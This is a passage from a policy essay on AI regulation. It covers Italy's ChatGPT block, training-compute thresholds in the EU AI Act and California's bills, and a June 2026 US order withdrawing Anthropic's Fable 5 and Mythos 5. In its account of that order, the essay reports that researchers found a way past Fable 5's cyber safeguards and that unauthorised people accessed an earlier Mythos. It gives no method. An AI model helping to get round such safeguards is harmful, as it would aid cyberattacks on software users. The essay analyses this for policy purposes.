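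The effect is also suspiciously large. If a firm worth 15 times its annual profit lost all its profit for four weeks, a thirteenth of a year, its value should fall by about 0.5 percent. No firm can have lost more than that merely by going without a chatbot for a month, so investors must have been reacting to something else, perhaps a fear that Italy would regulate AI harshly for years. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards this explanation because exposed firms did not noticeably recover in the two months after access returned. But the lack of recovery would also fit a fall that had little to do with ChatGPT. The timing is also odd, because most of the gap between exposed and less exposed Italian shares opened well after the surprise. In a simple comparison, the gap was 1.5 percent after three days and 5.5 percent by the end.

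In the later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) concentrate on financial analysts, and the abstract does not mention the 9 percent result. They found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and that forecasts became less accurate. Comparing analysts of the same firm is a stronger method, because bad news about the firm reaches both groups. The finding is also much narrower, since it concerns one profession's work rather than the value of a national industry.

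Nobody measured what Italians gained in privacy, so none of these studies can say whether the block was worth its cost.

### Losing a tool and forgoing a better one

ChatGPT was four months old when the block began, and few firms depended on it. Many companies have since built AI models into their products and daily work, so suddenly losing access today could interrupt services their customers use, which would raise the cost. But users also had few alternatives in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Bard was limited to a waiting list and did not launch in the EU until July. Users can now choose among many comparable services or run a published model themselves. A block on one product might therefore cost less now than in 2023, but a block on all of them would almost certainly cost more.

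The Italian figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of orders that withdraw a product already in use, such as the American government's order on two Anthropic models in June 2026. They are a poor guide to the cost of a halt, because people would keep the models they already have and wouldn't need to look for a VPN or rearrange unfinished projects.

A halt could still cause a much larger loss. Suppose a chatbot raises a worker's output by 6 percent. Losing it for four weeks loses the worker about a quarter of a week's output, plus some time finding a substitute. Suppose instead that a halt leaves the chatbot available but prevents the release of a better model at the start of each year, each of which would have added another 2 percentage points. The worker forgoes about one week's output in the first year, two in the second and three in the third. The three-year total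 is roughly 26 times the loss from the four-week block, although the worker never notices an interruption. There is no such loss if the better models would not have raised the worker's output.

The second calculation depends on how much the missing models would have added, not on the 6 percent. No study of an existing product can measure that amount. Researchers could study Italy's loss because the French still had ChatGPT. Under an international halt that worked, no country would have the missing models, so there would be no one to compare with.

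## Training-compute thresholds in EU and California law

A general law on AI has to define what it covers, whereas Italy's regulator could block ChatGPT with an order that named one company. The EU and California both rely partly on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the heaviest duties for models apply to developers of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a year later he signed another with the same threshold but lighter duties.

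### How the EU Act decides what it covers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products, and for the models inside them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to. Much of this also describes ordinary software, so the definition's scope depends heavily on the word "infers". The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, also excluded chess programs that search possible moves with hand-written rules. A chess program that had learned from recorded games would presumably count as an AI system.

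This definition is vague and nearly as broad as the American list of 2018, but it costs the makers of harmless products very little because the Act ties most duties to particular uses. A spam filter, for example, is probably an AI system, yet its maker has almost no duties. The Act bans a few uses, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that reads employees' emotions. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the top fine for a banned use as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Other uses count as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers, and companies that supply products for them must test and document those products.

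The Act defines a "general-purpose" model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. No developer could apply that definition with much confidence. The European Commission thought it infeasible to list every task such a model must perform, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a proxy. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

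The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the compute threshold but falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe. A weather-forecasting model trained with the same compute also falls outside, because it doesn't generate language, images or video. A model trained with less compute can fall inside if it is general enough. These exceptions make the definition fairer but less certain, since a developer near the threshold has to judge how general its own model is. They also exclude a model that only designs DNA sequences, however much compute was used to train it, although biological weapons are among the dangers that worry lawmakers most.

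To justify the figure of 10^23, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including a model's weights). The results ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, was the only one below the threshold, while the smallest, with 600 million, was above it because its developer had used far more data. The Act's preamble treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data, so the two tests appear to give opposite results for both models.

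### The presumption of systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

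Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Because they plan large training runs well in advance, they may have to give notice before training ends. A developer can argue in the notification that its model doesn't belong in the category, for example by showing that it scores well below the leading models on benchmarks. The Commission requires the developer to supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and it doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

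The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. This partly corrects for under-inclusion, provided the Commission notices the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The rule exempts thousands of companies that make small adjustments from these duties. But removing a published model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction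 of that compute, so somebody could make a model considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider.

Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties if their model is below the systemic-risk threshold and anyone may use, change and redistribute it. A licence doesn't qualify if it makes companies with very many users ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The American control on model weights, by contrast, exempted published models of any size.

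The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Developers have had to publish these summaries for new models since August 2025, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give them until August 2027 for models released before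 then. The requests suggest that compliance was patchy before the Commission could impose fines, but they do not prove that any of the companies broke the law.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the computer performs two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

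Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same model reaches the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens, and training it on 25 trillion takes 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half its peak speed, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 5.6 million hours of chip time, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly reports a figure just under 10^25 may therefore have used up to 1.3 × 10^25.

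The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold of 10^25, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25, which is above it.

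*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. At least three of them have a known size and token count, so we can use them to check how well the EU threshold picks out the most advanced models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
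|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

All three fall below 10^25, and far below California's 10^26. The estimates leave out later rounds of training, but those would have had to triple R1's total for it to reach the EU threshold. That threshold would therefore have missed some of the models that experts considered the most capable five months before the EU's duties for models began to apply. The other five models on the list came from larger companies or from developers that disclose less, and several probably exceeded 10^25.

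### Why a fixed threshold loses accuracy

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^24 after two years, a ninth as much. At the same rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take only 10^23 after a little over four years. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that somewhat slower rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 6.3 over two years.

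According to the same article, the training compute of notable and frontier models also grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. If that growth continued, a model trained with as much compute as the leading models of its time would have used between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth as much as the leading models two years later.

Growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, but developers also need less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower it. Which matters more depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities implies, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. The Commission has confirmed that it doesn't regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. But if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone make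 a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, since a dangerous model doesn't become safer when more capable ones appear. In a similar case in the 1990s, American officials mostly raised the limits on computer exports as faster computers came onto the market.

Europe also faces pressure to raise its threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who often warns about its dangers, supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without passing a new law. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), it made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic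 risk, which might have reduced its reliance on compute. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

#### Later training, longer answers and distillation

Developers now do a good deal of training after the main run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. An estimate based only on the original training data misses this computation, so the European Commission counts all the computation over a model's whole life. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 and the model passes the 10^25 threshold, perhaps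 long after its release.

The training total doesn't include computation done when the model is used. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning takes a hundred times as many. Longer reasoning often produces much better answers to hard problems but doesn't change the model's legal status. Regulators can therefore infer less from a training threshold about what a model can do for a user who is willing to pay for a long answer.

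Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, weakens the measure further. The Commission counts the computation used to generate training data that isn't public, but not the computation used to train the model that produces the outputs, often called the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then generates a trillion tokens of private training data. This takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters then trains on 15 trillion tokens, including these, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's legal total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, although it may have gained much of the teacher's ability.

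Counting the teacher model's training compute would add its full total to every small model distilled from it, and the law would then cover many harmless products. But excluding it lets a company build a large model, accept the duties for it, and then use it to produce small models that are subject to far fewer duties.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds acknowledge these problems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list algorithmic progress, evasion and dangerous specialised models that need little compute among the limits of their own proposal. They argue that the alternatives are worse, because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas large-scale training requires thousands of physical chips, a lot of electricity and products from a few suppliers. *The Role of Compute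 Thresholds* adds that others can verify a developer's compute estimate after training. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because they can't afford to reach it.

The article therefore defends compute as a filter. Regulators should examine models above the threshold more closely before deciding what to require of them. In the invented example of 200 models, full compliance for the 38 above the low threshold cost $76 million, although only 8 of them were dangerous. If regulators instead screened all 38 for $100,000 each and applied the full duties only to the 8, the total would be $19.8 million. That is less than the $22 million cost of the high threshold, and it covers three more dangerous models.

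This assumes that the screening makes no mistakes, which is optimistic given the state of AI testing. Screening also misses the two dangerous models below the low threshold, because nobody examines them. A threshold used as a filter should therefore be low, and the examination that follows should be cheap. The EU has only partly done this. Its rebuttal procedure could work as a screening stage, but a developer must meet all the duties while it waits for an answer.

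### California's two bills

Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with a second test. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The cost test was meant to protect small developers. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations take 56 million hours of chip time and cost $112 million, so the bill applies. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $56 million and is exempt, and the bill applies only above about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold as computing became cheaper, even though better algorithms were making each operation more useful. From 2027, a state agency could have reset the compute figure.

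Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a company used the model in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide, as the three frontier models below the EU line show. That is a reason to cover some smaller models as well, but not to exempt the largest. His point about settings is strong for software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how it is used. It is weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the attacker chooses the setting.

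The governor then asked for the study by Bommasani and colleagues, who described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary". They advised officials to plan for changing the numbers and, if necessary, the measure itself. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the compute threshold at 10^26, so his objection to compute can't have been decisive. It replaces the training-cost test with a revenue test, reserving the heavier duties for developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

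| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Second test | None, but developers can rebut and the Commission can designate | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Modified models | More than a third of the original compute | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | No separate line; later training counts towards the total |
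| Main duties | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Safety plan, audits, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, report on risks and incidents |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

#### Regulating the company

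The revenue test is a partial step towards regulating companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a fuller version of this approach in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They proposed a trigger based on the developer, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In their view, much of the danger depends on how well a company guards its weights, what it does with models before release, and whether its staff can report problems. A rule for the company can cover all of these, as well as the small models it distils from large ones. Officials also don't have to rewrite the rule whenever developers find a new way to train models.

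Spending and revenue are also proxies, and they can fail in different ways. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26, SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties, because the company would have almost no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would handle this case better. Neither test would cover a small firm that makes a published model more dangerous, so lawmakers would probably have to combine a rule for large companies with one about models or uses.

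### Duties to test and limits on capability

None of the training-compute thresholds in force in the EU and California limits what a developer may build. A company that crosses 10^25 or 10^26 operations has to test, document and report, and may then train a model using 10^27. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to a limit, because it would have forbidden releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The EU's power to restrict a model is also a limit, but the Commission has to invoke it against a particular model, and crossing the threshold doesn't trigger it automatically.

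If a duty to test covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer pays for unnecessary tests, but if a cap on training compute covers the same model, nobody gets to use it and everything it would have been worth is lost. The argument for using compute as a first filter therefore doesn't apply to the caps in some drafts of an international treaty, unless developers can get an exemption.

Duties and caps also create different incentives. Few developers would train a weaker model to avoid a duty that adds $2 million in compliance costs to a $100 million training run. A cap gives every leading developer a reason to train up to the limit and to work on efficiency. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer under a cap of 10^25 FLOP could in two years build what now takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level just to hold capability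 steady, and each reduction would cover more small developers.

### Estimates of compliance cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, the best-known official estimate for the EU, forecast that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These forecasts are for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The assessment did not estimate the cost of the 10^25 threshold, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

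The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, published a much higher estimate that July. It forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent, and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The center took its inputs from a study the Commission had ordered, which put the cost of compliance at up to €29,277 for a system worth €170,000, or 17 percent of the system's value.

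The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had led that study, replied that its figures had been misread. The 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Counting only high-risk systems is enough to reduce the €31 billion to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. Up to €330,000 of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing. Many companies already have one, but a start-up selling its first medical product might not, so the high figure could be about right for some small firms.

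The EU has since postponed the main deadline for the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. When the Commission proposed its digital package in November 2025, it claimed savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity rules, so the AI share is smaller. Part of the saving is only postponed spending. Under the 2021 study's figures, a quality management system costs about €71,400 a year to maintain, so a company that waits 16 months saves around €95,000 but still pays for the set-up eventually. A company that prepared for the original deadline has already paid for the set-up.

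American estimates are no more reliable. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with three new rules. Two came from California's privacy regulator and required companies to assess privacy risks and to let consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third was a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security, under President Biden, to make developers of the most advanced models report every quarter.

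| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Reports on advanced models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs. The first-year figures don't support this very well, since ChatGPT's estimates were below the official number for the reporting rule and mostly below it for automated decisions. Claude's estimate for the reporting rule was four times ChatGPT's. The chatbots' estimates agreed more for later years, when all of them were higher than the official ones. But the chatbots had no records of hours actually worked, so their answers are guesses, and Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic". He also cites a review by congressional auditors that found one official estimate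 too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

His ten-year totals also look wrong, because they are much larger than the official figures imply. He puts the official cost of the privacy risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over a decade. The official figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to less than $0.8 billion even before discounting. His totals for automated decisions are also about ten times what the official inputs produce.

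The number of companies a rule covers affects the total far more than these disputes about hours. California's privacy rules could reach 52,326 businesses, and at 120 hours each, the risk assessments alone would take 6.3 million hours. The federal reporting rule would have covered at most 15 companies and taken them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Trade groups called that estimate far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed that reporting would cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is under 1 percent of the $100 million training cost in SB 1047. But it covers only reporting, and the EU also requires developers to test their models and protect them from theft, which would cost a good deal more.

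## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The EU and California each set a threshold and left developers to work out whether their models were above it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead restricted two models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a letter to Anthropic. Within five hours no customer could use either model. Anthropic restored access 19 days later.

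### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A small group of partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to help them defend software. American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

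On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of the next day, which may both be true. An official said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

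At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard reported that the company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

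After two weeks of talks, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" on 26 June, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Tunisian website Noqta reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

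### Deemed exports and the line by nationality

Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The rule makes sense for technical secrets, because a person can memorise them and take them home.

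Lutnick applied the same idea to using a chatbot. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian in Texas and, on a literal reading, an American in Paris. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. OpenAI blocked users in Italy by internet address in 2023, but an address shows a person's approximate location, not their citizenship. Many people use a model through another company's software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing on Mondaq, noted that the order could cover internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. Anthropic would then have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and perhaps of their customers too. It might have collected that information over several months, but the order took effect immediately.

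Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew all this and wanted the model gone for everybody. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw it entirely before they sent the letter, which supports this reading. If so, nationality was only a legal means and the order did what officials intended, but if they meant Americans to keep access, the distinction by nationality failed completely.

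The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The foreign employees received an exemption two weeks later.

The order worked very well as a ban on everyone. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5's share of the work they labelled with a Claude model fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent. Users could not get around the order with a VPN, as Italians had done when ChatGPT was blocked, because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the servers the models ran on. This is good evidence that governments can enforce limits on AI, at least where a company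 obeys the law and keeps its weights private.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and without publishing a rule. BIS had used such letters to stop chip sales, but never for an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the two grounds Lutnick gave, and the problems with each, in an article on Mondaq.

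**Emerging technology.** The 2018 Act that led to BIS's list of AI research fields also allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but it requires the government to identify them through a process of consultation and public notice. On 18 June four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. The law also defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile qualifies, but Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for.

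Rozenshtein suggests that a model's outputs could count as technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and that Anthropic cannot have released outputs that nobody has yet asked for.

**Military intelligence.** BIS may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some basis in fact, given reports about the models. But Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to restrict access for every foreigner. An order limited to those countries would have been easier to defend in court, but it would have achieved much less, since Anthropic already blocked its products in China and a spy using a Canadian address would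 have kept access.

Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that access to online software was not an export. A model's user receives answers to questions, but never the weights or the code. The House of Representatives seems to have thought that BIS needed a new law to control such access, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

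The government's best argument is probably that rivals can gradually acquire the technology through distillation, which means training their own models on a model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review doubts that a court would accept the argument. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

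Commerce's unenforced entry for AI models, 4E091, was no help, because it covered only weights.

Rozenshtein still thought the legal case plausible. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the laws behind it allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later. Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a law that covers access to AI models. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

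### Naming a product without a capability test

Lutnick's letter named the models it covered, as Italy's order against ChatGPT had, so it didn't need to define AI. But he gave no reason for choosing these two models. Developers of similar models therefore couldn't tell whether they would receive the same order, and Anthropic couldn't tell what change would satisfy the government.

#### The government's case

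David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, explained the government's position the following day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration had then acted reluctantly and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem.

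Others supported parts of this account. A Lawfare article faulted Anthropic for brushing off the concerns that officials had passed on. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the officials had not raised this in their conversations about Fable 5.

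The government had good reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards. Unauthorised people had already gained access to an earlier version of Mythos in April. Officials who learn that someone has bypassed such safeguards cannot find out in an afternoon how much further an attacker might get.

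#### Anthropic's reply and the missing standard

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It said that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the research report, which she had received from Anthropic. More than 120 security and technology professionals also asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

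If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But tests of weaker models cannot show what else people might get from Fable 5 once they were past its safeguards, which was the government's larger worry. Anthropic says that government testers found both its old and its new safeguards extremely strong. That is relevant evidence, but Commerce has not published an evaluation that outsiders could check.

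Whether Anthropic's claim about halting all releases is right depends on the standard the government applied. If any partial way round a model's safeguards is enough reason to withdraw it, the claim is probably right, since every leading model has such weaknesses. An administration official described a different standard to Axios, saying that other models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that the government would want to review anything at "Mythos level or above". That standard would have spared every other model on the market in June, but it would cover more of them as competitors caught up, and nobody outside the government knew how officials measured the level. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and what it would take to lift the order. Gold (2026) noted in *White House lifts export control on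 Anthropic* that when Commerce did lift it, neither side explained what had changed in Fable 5. Anthropic later said that it had trained a better filter.

Without a published standard, it is also hard to rule out a political motive. According to Fortune, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Some evidence supports him, because the White House also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June and said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

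OpenAI had received a request, not an order. A person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to defy the White House. An order against two products can therefore restrict many others, without any text that developers could read or challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it in the temporary control category it used for mapping software in 2020. Developers would then at least know which features were covered.

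### What the withdrawal cost

Hua's study of software developers is the only good measurement of what users lost. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that projects accepted within seven days, comparing the 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The Fable 5 users' acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than during the suspension, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the result is compatible with no effect.

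This effect is small. Developers in this group open about five pull requests a day on average, or about 95 over 19 days. If the estimate held for all 95, losing Fable 5 would have meant about one fewer accepted within a week, or about four fewer at the top of the interval.

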